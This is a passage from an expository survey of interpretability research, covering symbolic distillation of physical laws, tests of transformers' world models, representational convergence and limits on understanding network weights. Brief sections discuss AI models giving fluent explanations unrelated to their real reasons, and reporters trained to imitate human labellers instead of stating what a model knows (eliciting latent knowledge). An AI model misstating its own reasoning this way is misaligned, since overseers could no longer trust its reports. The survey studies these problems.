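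A conversation is also harder to evaluate than a set of puzzles. Kim and colleagues point out that the learner's answers become part of the method, because they determine what the model explains next. Two people with the same question may get quite different lessons, so it is hard to reproduce results or identify what helped. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as stand-ins for human learners in some tests, but maintain that success at the final task is still critical. A stand-in may help find confusing explanations, but, like AlphaZero's student networks, it can't establish that a person would learn from an explanation.

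Unlike examples alone, conversation carries the risk that a language model will give a fluent reason unrelated to why it chose the move. Testing the learner on new puzzles would expose a useless reason, but not one that helps the learner while misstating why the model chose the move. To detect that, the test would have to include positions where the stated reason favours a different move from the one the model chooses, and the learner would have to predict the model's choice.

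The nearby negatives could be adapted for people in the same way. Alongside positions where AlphaZero's surprising move is right, a final test could include positions that look almost the same but in which some detail makes the natural move better. In the bishop example, one such position would give Black's king another defence, so that the queen sacrifice fails even with the pawn on h6. This would distinguish players who had learned the concept from those who had merely learned to expect surprises, because the latter would sacrifice the queen in both positions.

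## Turning a learned model into equations or programs, and checking that it learned the right law

The grandmasters in the AlphaZero study had to learn from examples because nobody could state the concepts. In *symbolic distillation*, researchers try to extract an exact statement, either an equation or a short program, from a trained network. They have recovered some physical laws this way, mostly when they built a good deal of physics into the network beforehand.

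### From a network to a formula

Researchers can also look for a formula directly in the data, using *symbolic regression*, which searches combinations of variables, constants and operations for one that is both short and accurate. The difficulty is that there are so many combinations. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an unknown function, f, applied to a sum of 100 terms, each computed by another unknown function, g. If each function has a billion candidates, searching for both at once means searching 10¹⁸ pairs. A network with separate parts for f and g can learn both from the data first, and then two searches of a billion candidates each are enough.

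Their method has four steps.

1. Build a network whose parts match the structure of the problem. For particles that attract or repel one another, they use a *graph network*. Its edge function takes two particles and computes a list of numbers, called a message. The network adds up the messages that reach each particle, and its node function turns the total into a prediction, here the particle's acceleration.
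2. Train the whole network on the data, without specifying what the messages should contain.
3. Record the inputs and outputs of one part, and search for a short formula that reproduces them.
4. Put the formula in place of that part and refit its constants to the original data.

Step 3 has to balance accuracy against length. Cranmer and colleagues choose the formula for which the logarithm of the error falls most per unit of added complexity. Suppose a search for how a force depends on the distance r returns the candidates below. Complexity is the number of symbols in each formula, with r² written as r × r.

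| Formula | Complexity | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 4 | – |
| 12/r | 3 | 2 | 0.35 |
| 12/r² | 5 | 0.1 | 1.50 |
| 12/r² + 0.1r | 9 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

The last formula is the most accurate, but its extra term buys very little, so the method picks 12/r².

This works only if the messages are compact. Cranmer and colleagues simulated groups of four or eight particles under known forces and checked how well the true forces accounted for the messages. For inverse-square attraction in two dimensions, the forces explained less than 1% of the variation when each message had 100 unrestricted numbers. This rose to 99% when the researchers limited each message to two numbers or penalised large numbers. For electrically charged particles, however, the penalty failed completely and only the two-number limit worked. Cranmer and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't always recover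 the law.

One formula that they did recover, for inverse-square attraction in three dimensions, was

message ≈ (0.021Δx − 0.077Δy) m₂ / r³.

Here Δx and Δy are separations along two axes, and m₂ is the mass of the particle exerting the pull. A separation divided by r³ shrinks as 1/r², so this is the right law. The formula mixes Δx and Δy because nothing forces the network to use the researchers' axes. It leaves out the mass of the particle being pulled, presumably because the network only had to predict acceleration, where that mass cancels.

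Cranmer and colleagues also tried a problem with no known answer. They took 215,854 clumps of dark matter, called halos, from a simulation of the universe, and predicted how much the density at each halo exceeded the average. From their network they derived a new formula with an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand. The new formula has seven adjustable constants and the old one has three, so the extra flexibility alone should reduce the error somewhat. In a harder test, they left out the densest 20% of halos during fitting. The network's error rose from 0.063 on the other halos to 0.142 on the excluded ones, while the formula's error rose only from 0.081 to 0.089. A short formula can therefore be more reliable than the network it came from. But this formula is still a hypothesis about the universe, because they tested it only on the simulation they derived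 it from and left most of its physical interpretation to later work.

### Newton's law from Solar System data

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, applied the same approach to the real Solar System. They used NASA's record of the positions and velocities of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) at half-hour intervals from 1980 to 2013, training on the first 30 years and testing on the last three. Astronomers calculate this kind of record, called an ephemeris, by fitting a gravitational model to observations, so it is much cleaner than raw measurements.

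For each pair of bodies, the network computes the force on one body from their separation and one adjustable number per body, then applies the opposite force to the other. It adds up the forces on each body and divides the total by that body's number, so the number acts as a mass. Training adjusts the force function and the masses together to match the accelerations in the data, with the Sun's mass fixed at 1. In the test years, the squared relative error in the accelerations averaged about 0.2%, which is a typical error of around 4%.

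A symbolic regression program called PySR then tried over a hundred million formulas, built from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, on 500 recorded forces. The formula with the best score was

**F** = −G M₁M₂ **r** / r³,

which is Newton's law of gravitation. The learned masses were wrong by 9.1% on average. When Lemos and colleagues put the formula into the network and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6%. The formula also predicted orbits more accurately than the network had.

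The mass estimates were least accurate for bodies that barely affect the others, such as Saturn's small moons Phoebe and Hyperion. These bodies would move in almost the same way whatever their mass, so the data barely constrain it.

Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that they built Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration) and third law (equal and opposite forces) into the network, and that they rotated the data at random so that the network would treat all directions alike. The method still had to discover how the force depends on mass and distance. The result is good evidence that symbolic distillation can fill a gap in a theory whose framework is known, but not that it can find the framework, which Newton also had to do.

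### Strategies as short programs

A strategy is harder to write as an equation, but it can be written as a program. Krishnan, Potts and colleagues, in *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, express chess tactics as rules in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Their rule for a fork proposes a move if the moved piece would then attack two opposing pieces. Such rules propose moves, whereas the motifs that Press and Golubev used only classified positions.

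A search program learned rules from 1,297 positions in beginners' chess games, with the beginner's move as a positive example and other moves as negative ones. It looked for rules that fitted many positives and few negatives. On 100 new positions, the moves chosen by the rules were closer in quality to the beginners' moves than random moves were, as measured by the chess engine Stockfish.

Krishnan and colleagues' first experiment did not measure how much playing strength is lost when a strategy is turned into a short program. They report no ratings or match results, and their rules imitate beginners, not a strong network. Their second experiment does measure performance. It uses a simple grid world where programs written in the teaching language Karel control an agent. A transformer trained on 50,000 programs wrote new ones for six tasks with a maximum score of 1.1. Its best programs scored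 1.1 for climbing stairs and 1.0 for a maze, but only 0.35 for the four-corners task and 0.23 for cleaning a house. An earlier method did no better on the last two, despite trying thousands of programs to the transformer's fewer than 60. Short programs may be a poor way to express strategies for these two tasks, or the searches may have missed good programs. To find out, researchers would need to compare the programs with an unrestricted network on the same tasks.

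Krishnan and colleagues also leave it to future work to test whether the rules help players. By the standard applied to the grandmasters, a readable rule counts as a human-comprehensible concept only after someone has used it successfully on new positions.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Distillation is only as good as the network, and a network can predict well without having learned the law that generated its data. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on taxi routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north". One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes after street lengths were varied to imitate traffic, and a third from random wandering.

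The networks scored very well on ordinary tests. Between 96% and 99% of their routes for new pairs of start and destination were valid, and the first network found the shortest route 97% of the time. Nearly all their next turns were legal, and linear probes identified the current intersection at least 91% of the time.

However, a high rate of legal moves may be weak evidence that a model tracks the board. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board makes a legal move over 99% of the time.

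They therefore added two tests that look further ahead. *Compression* checks whether a network allows the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection and share a destination. *Distinction* checks whether it allows different continuations when the intersections or destinations differ. They also forced detours by replacing some of the network's turns with random legal ones. The last four columns give the share of routes that remained valid at different probabilities of a detour at each turn.

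| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | No detours | 1% | 10% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Shortest, varied | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Random | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

The networks trained on efficient routes performed very poorly after a few wrong turns. The network trained on random routes still performed well, even though it failed the compression test half the time. That test is very strict, because a pair of routes scores zero if even one continuation is allowed after one route and not the other. A turn counts as allowed if its probability is above 1%, so a pair could fail because a turn had a probability of 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after the other.

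Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the third network's routes. It had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so such errors don't explain the network's map.

*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) disputes what the strange map shows. Its analysis of the activations and mechanisms of a network trained on random routes found a "highly faithful internal map" of Manhattan. A map drawn from outputs can't show whether the network's internal map is wrong or whether the network fails to track its position on an accurate one. The paper also concludes that the internal map isn't enough to explain how the network navigates. The finding of a faithful map weakens the case that the third network lacks one, but not the case against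 the two networks that failed after detours.

The failures also depend on the training objective. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) compared several objectives on the same taxi data. A transformer trained to predict its own next internal state did best after detours, and it gave identical continuations for 71% of pairs of routes to the same place. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports gains in compression and robustness from predicting several turns at once. So the weakness seems to come partly from training on one turn at a time, and not from the transformer architecture itself.

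The 2024 tests also support the board-editing experiments on Othello. A network trained on random games did well on both compression and distinction and kept playing almost perfectly when it was forced to change moves, while the network trained on championship games failed.

### The inductive-bias probe

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test a network by teaching it a new task from a few examples. Many rules fit those examples, and the network's *inductive bias* is its tendency to learn some of those rules rather than others. If the network represents Othello games by their board positions, what it learns about one list of moves should carry over to another list that leads to the same board.

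The test works as follows.

1. Give every board a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Train a copy of the network further on 100 lists of moves, each with the label of the board it leads to.
3. Record the labels that this copy predicts for new lists.
4. Repeat with 100 sets of labels, starting from the original network each time.

Each copy should give the same label to two lists that lead to the same board, and copies should often give different labels to lists that lead to different boards. Each property has a score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative network. If two equivalent lists got the same label in 75% of copies, and guessing would give 50%, the first score would be 0.5.

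A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating move lists that lead to the same board alike and 0.62 for separating different boards. An untrained copy scored 0.71 and 0.84. On a simpler task, tracking a position on a line of five squares, a trained transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68, while an LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group boards by their legal moves, since predicting legal moves was the networks' only task. The transformer's score for separating boards was 0.63 when the boards had different legal moves, but 0.46 when they had the same ones.

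These results are compatible with the linear probes that read the Othello board almost perfectly, because they measure something else. The random-label probe assigns each board a label at random, so two boards that differ by one disc are no more likely to share a label than any other pair. A network that encodes each square accurately would still tend to give them the same label, which would lower its score. On a more natural task, predicting which player has more discs, training on Othello raised the transformer's accuracy from 75% to 96%, so it had clearly learned something useful about the board, although neither of its random-label probe scores had improved. Across networks, better scores on this probe correlated with better performance on such tasks, with coefficients between 0.46 and 0.97. The probe may therefore be a fair guide to which network will adapt best, but a low score doesn't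 show that a network has no model of the board.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

The same study trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems. The transformer predicted the planets' positions very accurately, with a squared error one step ahead about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions, but repeating the last position would explain about 99.8%, because planets move so little between observations.

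In Newtonian mechanics, the state of a planet and its sun consists of their masses, relative position and relative velocity. For the inductive-bias probe, Vafa and colleagues used labels that were simple functions of this state. The network often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

They then trained it further to predict gravitational force. After seeing 1% of the true forces in our Solar System, it predicted the rest badly. They also trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and applied symbolic regression to its predictions. Newton's law says that the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r². Five samples of predictions gave five different formulas, including

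F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)),

which doesn't depend on distance at all. When the same procedure used a simple predictor that was given the true state, it recovered Newton's law all five times.

None of the formulas resembled Newton's law, but this doesn't establish Vafa and colleagues' further conclusion that the network behaves as if it had a separate law for each sample. All five samples came from the same trained network, and if its predictions follow no short formula, a search may return a different bad one for every sample.

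One objection is that the data may have contained too little information about mass. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, and their suns hardly moved, so a planet's mass barely affected its orbit. Lemos and colleagues had the same problem with small moons. No network could learn from such orbits how the force depends on the planet's mass. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by supplying two true forces from each test system, so that only the effect of distance was left to learn. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and symbolic regression still gave a wrong law, F ∝ m₁/eʳ, so missing information about mass can't be the whole explanation.

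Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. The vectors for these tokens start out random, so neighbouring intervals are as unrelated as distant ones until training connects them. In the released network, a linear probe of these vectors explained only 86% of the variation in the coordinates, and a circular orbit turned into a blurred cloud. A network with such a poor map of space can't calculate distances well enough to find an inverse-square law. Using fewer intervals or more data improved the map. Liu and colleagues also remedied the problem by supplying the coordinates as ordinary numbers and adding noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up.

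They also changed how far back the network could look. Under Newton's laws, a planet's next position follows approximately from the last two:

**r**(t + Δt) ≈ 2**r**(t) − **r**(t − Δt) + **a**(t)Δt²,

where the acceleration **a** is −GM**r**/r³. Another way to predict the orbit is to fit an ellipse to many past positions and continue along it, as Kepler might have done. Liu and colleagues report that networks with a long view of the past fitted ellipses, while networks restricted to the most recent positions developed representations of the force.

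This plausibly explains the original failure, but the researchers chose the restriction knowing which law they wanted, much as Lemos and colleagues built in Newton's laws of motion. Every sun in the new set of orbits also has the same mass, so the set can't show whether a network would learn how the force depends on mass.

### Why these failures don't contradict the theorems

Richens and colleagues prove that an agent must have an accurate model of its environment if it does well enough on every goal up to a certain depth. The taxi and orbit networks learned to predict the next token in typical sequences, and doing that well on average doesn't meet the theorem's condition. Vafa and colleagues prove a related result in the 2024 paper, that a network has recovered the map if it identifies exactly which turns are legal after every possible valid route. Their result doesn't guarantee this for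 a network that is right after nearly all typical routes.

The taxi networks are closer to agents than the orbit network, since each one receives a destination. The network trained on shortest routes reached its destination 99% of the time when it chose every turn, but only 8% when a tenth of its turns were detours. It therefore fails from many places where a competent driver could still succeed. The network trained on random routes comes closer to meeting the theorem's condition and seems to have the better map. This fits the theorem but is weak evidence for it, because that network was also much larger and learned from about 30 times as many routes.

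The orbit network is different. Access to its predictions would already provide a good approximation to the transition function, at least for solar systems like those in its training data, and the theorem guarantees only that. Newton's law describes the same motion far more briefly, using forces and masses that never appear in a list of positions, and the proof doesn't imply that a network must find it. If a network predicts orbits by fitting ellipses, even a perfect distillation of it would give Kepler's ellipses instead of Newton's law.

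## Whether a system's concepts match human ones

A network that predicts orbits by fitting ellipses uses an idea people recognise from Kepler, but another network might rely on something that matches nothing in human physics. If trained systems mostly share our concepts, researchers only have to find them and name them correctly; otherwise, familiar names may mislead people about what the systems are doing.

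### Natural abstractions

The *natural abstraction hypothesis* holds that the environment favours certain summaries, so different capable learners tend to arrive at the same ones. For example, a flask of gas contains far too many molecules to track, but its temperature captures almost everything about one part of the flask that helps to predict a distant part. Any learner that needs to predict how gases behave therefore has a reason to track temperature.

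Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give part of this idea a mathematical form. A *latent* is a variable that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. A latent is *natural* if it meets two conditions for some set of observed parts:

- **Mediation:** given the latent, the parts are independent, so knowing one part no longer helps to predict another.
- **Redundancy:** each part alone is enough to work out the latent. With two parts, this means that an observer can still recover it when either part is missing.

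Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. An observer who sees 600 heads in the first batch will expect about 600 in the second. But if she already knows that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the first batch doesn't help her predict the second, so the bias meets the mediation condition. She can also estimate the bias to within about 3 percentage points from either batch alone, so it approximately meets the redundancy condition. Single flips wouldn't work as the parts, because one flip gives very little evidence about the bias.

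Many observations have no natural latent. For example, two sisters' heights are correlated because they share genes and an upbringing, but nobody can work out that shared influence from one sister's height. In such cases, the theory does not guarantee that two learners will summarise the connection in compatible ways.

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem is about translating between models. Alice and Bob each have a model of the two batches. They make the same predictions about the flips, and each uses a latent that meets the mediation condition. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can calculate her latent from any such latent Bob might use if and only if hers is natural.

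A natural latent is enough because the two batches are independent given Bob's latent, so his latent must contain everything they have in common. That includes Alice's latent, since either batch determines it. The converse holds because Bob could use the complete first batch as his latent, or the complete second batch, and Alice can be sure of a translation in both cases only if each batch determines her latent.

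The theorem also covers approximate cases. Suppose Alice's latent is whether the first batch had more heads or more tails, and every bias was equally likely at the start. Seeing only the second batch then leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the latent. The theorem guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that a linear probe could carry out the translation. It requires the two agents to make the same predictions about the parts in question, although they may disagree about other things. If a concept lets AlphaZero foresee something that people miss, their predictions differ there and the theorem doesn't apply, so it is least useful for knowledge unique to the machine.

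The theorem also doesn't show that a learner will use natural latents, though Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that it often will. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the connection between the parts, which favours it in systems that can pass on only limited information, much as the need to save memory did in Wentworth's repaired regulator theorem. It is also the largest variable that every part reveals, which favours it in systems that can't rely on any single input. They point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, and infer that they must already have most of the candidate concepts. Their other evidence includes the similarity between separately trained neural networks.

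### Agreement between separately trained networks

Researchers can't compare two networks activation by activation, because corresponding units need not serve the same purpose. Instead, they compare which inputs produce similar activations within each network. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, did this for vision and language models using captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures with the closest activations in the vision model. They then found the ten captions closest to that picture's caption in the language model, and counted how many belonged to the same ten pictures. The score was the fraction that matched, so two matches gave 0.2.

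Huh and colleagues found that language models that were better at predicting text had representations more similar to those of vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a wider range of tasks also had representations more similar to one another. Huh and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They suggest that few representations suit many tasks, and that larger networks are more likely to be able to reach the best one. They acknowledge that different senses carry different information, which may prevent full convergence.

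Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons why larger networks can look more alike than they are. Some measures give higher scores to networks with more activations per layer, even if the networks are unrelated. Researchers also usually report the best match between any two layers, and deeper networks offer more pairs to choose from. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions among the pictures, repeated the whole analysis many times, and found a threshold, τ, that shuffled data rarely exceed. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the corrected score is

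max(0, (score − τ) / (1 − τ)).

A score of 0.4 with a threshold of 0.25 therefore becomes 0.2. Gröger and colleagues applied this adjustment to centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs. The correlation between CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks are converging on which inputs are close together, but not on the distances between them.

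Even the agreement about neighbours is fairly coarse. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, measured it with far more pictures. With 1,024 pictures, one vision model and one language model had a score of 0.135, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten, where chance would give about 0.01. With 15 million, the score fell to 0.008. In a small collection, there may be only a few other cars near a picture of a car, so they are its neighbours in both models. In a huge one, its neighbours in the vision model can be cars photographed from the same angle, while its neighbours in the language model are captions about the same make.

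Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections, so a defect in the measure doesn't fully explain the fall. The score for the mixed pair stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of pictures instead of the nearest ten. Vision and language models seem to share broad categories but organise the details differently. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, recent language models no longer followed the trend that Huh and colleagues had found.

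Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these studies seem to conflict partly because their criteria differ in strength. Two networks can give every input the same neighbours but place the inputs at different distances. They also show that correcting the best match over all layers for chance can remove a real trend, because the chance level varies with the model. In one family of language models, the correction changed the trend in CKA with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, the corrected trend kept its direction, so they regard convergence on distances as an open question.

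Similarity may also have little to do with learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones. Untrained models have learned nothing, so their similarity must come from their design and shared inputs. Researchers therefore need to compare a high CKA score with the score for untrained networks, as they must with probe scores.

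The best-supported conclusion is that capable networks agree about broad categories, which falls far short of showing that they share human concepts. People wrote the text and took the photographs that these networks learned from, so the networks may agree because they inherited the same human choices. They could also group things similarly for different reasons, as two wine tasters might sort bottles into similar groups, one by flavour and the other by price. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a related objection, that similar representations could reflect shared accidental correlations. Most of the evidence comes from models of text and images. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes the question as largely unexplored for networks that predict the effects of actions, which are closer to learned optimisers.

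AlphaZero learned chess only from its own games, so any human concepts it has didn't come from human data. McGrath and colleagues found many human chess concepts in its activations, which is some evidence that learning chess tends to produce those concepts. But they were looking for human concepts, so they couldn't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge lay outside them.

### A chess transformer on shuffled starting positions

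*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence that a strong network's concepts diverge from human ones. The paper studies a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays standard chess at grandmaster level without search. The model plays much worse at Chess960, where the back-rank pieces start in random order. The same strategic ideas apply in Chess960, but memorised openings don't help.

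They fitted probes for six concepts using an existing collection of 1,500 labelled positions, and had experts label 240 Chess960 positions, 40 per concept. One method looked for a concept vector with few non-zero entries, and another was logistic regression, an ordinary linear classifier. The table shows what percentage of positions the probes classified correctly after training on standard chess.

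| Concept | Vector, standard | Vector, Chess960 | Logistic, standard | Logistic, Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queenside pawn advance | 83.3 | 76.5 | 77.0 | 72.5 |
| Kingside pawn advance | 84.6 | 75.8 | 77.2 | 70.4 |
| Centre control | 77.2 | 72.9 | 70.6 | 69.2 |
| Knight outposts | 83.6 | 72.4 | 79.6 | 67.9 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3 | 71.3 | 72.9 | 63.3 |
| Central pawn play | 85.7 | 74.6 | 81.8 | 72.6 |

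Lomasov and colleagues describe the drop as 10–20% and take it as evidence that the network memorises patterns instead of understanding concepts. Their figures show smaller drops, from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points across all their methods. With 240 test positions, an accuracy of around 75% has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so the smallest drops could be chance, but chance is less likely to explain why accuracy fell with every method.

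But the probes themselves may have failed to generalise. In standard chess, a strong knight might often occur alongside a castled king, and a probe for strong knights could learn to rely on both. It would then do worse on Chess960 even if the network represented the knight equally well in both games. Fitting new probes to Chess960 positions might separate these explanations. When Lomasov and colleagues did this, accuracy fell further for all six concepts with logistic regression, but for only three with concept vectors. They had only 240 positions for both training and testing, so few that probes could score badly whatever the network had learned.

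They also measured accuracy at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the network's 18. It was typically 70–85% in the early layers and 50–65% by layer 15. They conclude that the representations that win games diverge from human thinking. There are other explanations:

1. Early layers are close to the input, and features such as advanced pawns are easy to see on the board. The main results don't include probes of the raw board or of an untrained network, so the early scores may owe little to learning.
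2. As with threats in AlphaZero, later layers may have discarded a concept after using it, or encoded it in a way that these probes can't read. A more flexible neural probe did worse than the other two methods, but it had to learn from about 81,000 activations per layer with at most 1,500 standard positions.

To test whether stronger players' concepts are less human, researchers would need to compare networks of different strength, or the same network at different stages of training. Comparing layers can't test this, because the later layers aren't a separate, stronger player. McGrath and colleagues compared stages of AlphaZero's training, and their probes for many human concepts improved as it learned.

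### Ontology mismatch

Even if a system shares a concept with us, it may be hard to train the system to report the information it has about that concept. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named this problem *eliciting latent knowledge*, where "latent" means hidden from the person asking.

Suppose researchers want to find out whether a chess network represents White's king as safe. They add a *reporter*, a component that outputs an answer from the network's activations, and train it on positions that grandmasters have labelled. Training could produce a reporter that translates the network's assessment, or one that predicts what a grandmaster would say. If the labels are all correct, both would get a perfect score. They would differ only in positions that grandmasters would misjudge, which is where what the network has learned would be most valuable.

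*Ontology mismatch* makes this worse. The network may have no concept of king safety, only hundreds of finer features that don't add up to it in any simple way. An honest reporter would then have to learn a complicated translation, and predicting the grandmasters might be easier. Sometimes there may be no right translation. For example, a physicist may be unable to say which of two distant events happened first, because in relativity the order can depend on who is measuring.

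Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that training can fail to produce honest answers even when a system's concepts match human ones. They assume that the developers and the system represent the world with the same variables, and call an answer honest if it is the one to which the system assigns the highest probability. If the training labels contain mistakes that a system can learn to predict, every system that performs optimally in training, and keeps doing so as its environment changes, will reproduce the mistakes. If the labels are perfect in training but the people who supply them would err elsewhere, training may still produce a system that imitates those people. This holds for any training method that doesn't favour one such optimal system over another.

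The second result shows only that this *may* happen, and it doesn't rule out methods that look inside the system. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability to provide feedback. In the chess example, researchers could edit the activations behind the network's assessment of the king and see whether the reporter's answer changes. But they would first have to find those activations, and with an ontology mismatch they may not know what to look for. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem can guarantee that a translation exists, but the grandmasters' labels still wouldn't distinguish the translator from the imitator.

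### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that people and machines divide the world into different concepts, and propose inventing words for the concepts that differ. Researchers who call a unit in a network a "sentiment" unit may assume that it represents what they mean by sentiment. A new label, such as *sentiment-M*, reminds them that the machine's version probably differs in ways they haven't discovered. A new word should be general enough to use often but specific enough to be informative.

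They consider the objection that the gap between human and machine concepts will close by itself as models improve. They reply that the gap may have narrowed while machines were approaching human ability, but machines that surpass people are likely to widen it. The evidence on convergence doesn't settle this, because networks could become more similar to each other while moving further from human concepts.

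A language model first converts each word it reads into a vector, called an embedding. Hewitt and colleagues add an embedding for an invented word and train only that embedding, so the new word must draw on abilities the model already had. For example, they train it on longer responses until using the word in a request produces longer responses. They made words for length and variety, which express human concepts to the model, and one for the model's own concept of a good response, which is meant to help people understand the model.

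Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, extended this to concepts such as flattery and incorrect answers, and asked models to explain the new words. One model described the word for incorrect answers as meaning "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". This isn't quite the original concept, since a wrong answer can be complete and coherent. The researchers checked such descriptions with a method they call *plug-in evaluation*, in which they put the description in the prompt and measured whether it had the intended effect on the model's responses.

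Some of the descriptions contained "machine-only synonyms", words that seem unrelated to a human reader but have a similar effect on the model. A description can therefore pass the plug-in test, which shows that it works on the model, and still mean nothing to a person.

This is the main objection to the proposal, and Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept it. They say that a new word lets people refer to a concept concisely but doesn't give them an understanding of it. You can ask for a "good-M" answer and get one without knowing what makes it good. The word may still help you learn, because it lets you request more examples, combine the concept with others and ask questions about it.

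Testing whether someone has understood the word requires a separate experiment, similar to the one with the grandmasters. A person could study responses that a model wrote with and without the word, then look at new pairs and say which response the word produced. In some of the new pairs, the nearest human concept should give the wrong answer. If "good-M" mostly meant "long and confident", someone who read it as just "good" would wrongly choose a short, correct response over a long, confident mistake.

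## What limits understanding of a large network's weights

A probe, a concept vector or an invented word such as "good-M" picks out one thing that a network represents. Some researchers have hoped for a complete account of how the weights produce everything the network does. The simplest obstacle is the number of weights.

### How much a trillion parameters can hold

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much information a language model can store in *How much do language models memorize?*. They trained small transformers on random sequences of tokens, which contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. If some random data takes 1,000 bits to write down, but only 300 with the help of the trained model's predictions, the model holds 700 bits of the data. The amount stored rose as they enlarged the dataset, up to a limit of about 3.6 bits per parameter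 (a number set by training, nearly always a weight). Storing each parameter with 32 binary digits instead of 16 raised the average limit only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

A trillion parameters would hold 450 gigabytes at 3.6 bits each. That is equivalent to a text of 75 billion words, at one byte per character and six characters per word, including the space. A person reading 250 words a minute would take about 570 years to read it without a break, or 1,700 years at eight hours a day.

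This is an enormous extrapolation, because the largest model in their table of capacities has 6.9 million parameters. The figure also depends on what a model stores and how often that information appears in training. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites experiments with invented biographies, in which models stored 2 bits per parameter after training on each fact 1,000 times and 1 bit after training on it 100 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 bits per parameter on random labels. But even at 0.8 bits, reading the contents of a trillion parameters nonstop would take more than 120 years.

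A network that stores a lot of information can't be explained both briefly and completely. Suppose a network has memorised 1,000 random ten-digit phone numbers, which amount to about 33,000 bits. No text much shorter than that could specify every number, because there are fewer short texts than possible lists. But we can explain in one sentence that the network matches a name to a stored entry and repeats the number. This leaves out the numbers but answers a useful question about how the network works. A targeted explanation can be short even if the network is huge, although finding it may take a lot of work.

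The argument applies only to knowledge that can't be summarised. A trillion-parameter network that had learned nothing except how to add would have a short and complete explanation. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorise particular examples until they reach capacity, and then start to replace them with general patterns. A large language model probably contains plenty of both memorised examples and general patterns.

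The number of weights is only part of the difficulty. The Leela chess network has 109 million weights, which at 3.6 bits each would hold about as much information as 80 long novels. A person could read that many novels in a little over two months of full-time work, yet researchers have explained only fragments of how Leela chooses its moves.

### Several explanations for one network

Researchers often explain a behaviour by finding a *circuit*, a subset of the network's components that work together to produce it. They then have to work out what algorithm the circuit carries out. More than one circuit may explain the same behaviour, and more than one algorithm may describe the same circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes research from the 1990s that instead sorted a network's activations into a limited number of states and modelled its decisions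 as steps between them.

Suppose a network receives two numbers, a and b, each 0 or 1, and has to answer yes if exactly one of them is 1. It has four internal units:

- h₁ = max(0, a − b)
- h₂ = max(0, b − a)
- h₃ = max(0, a + b)
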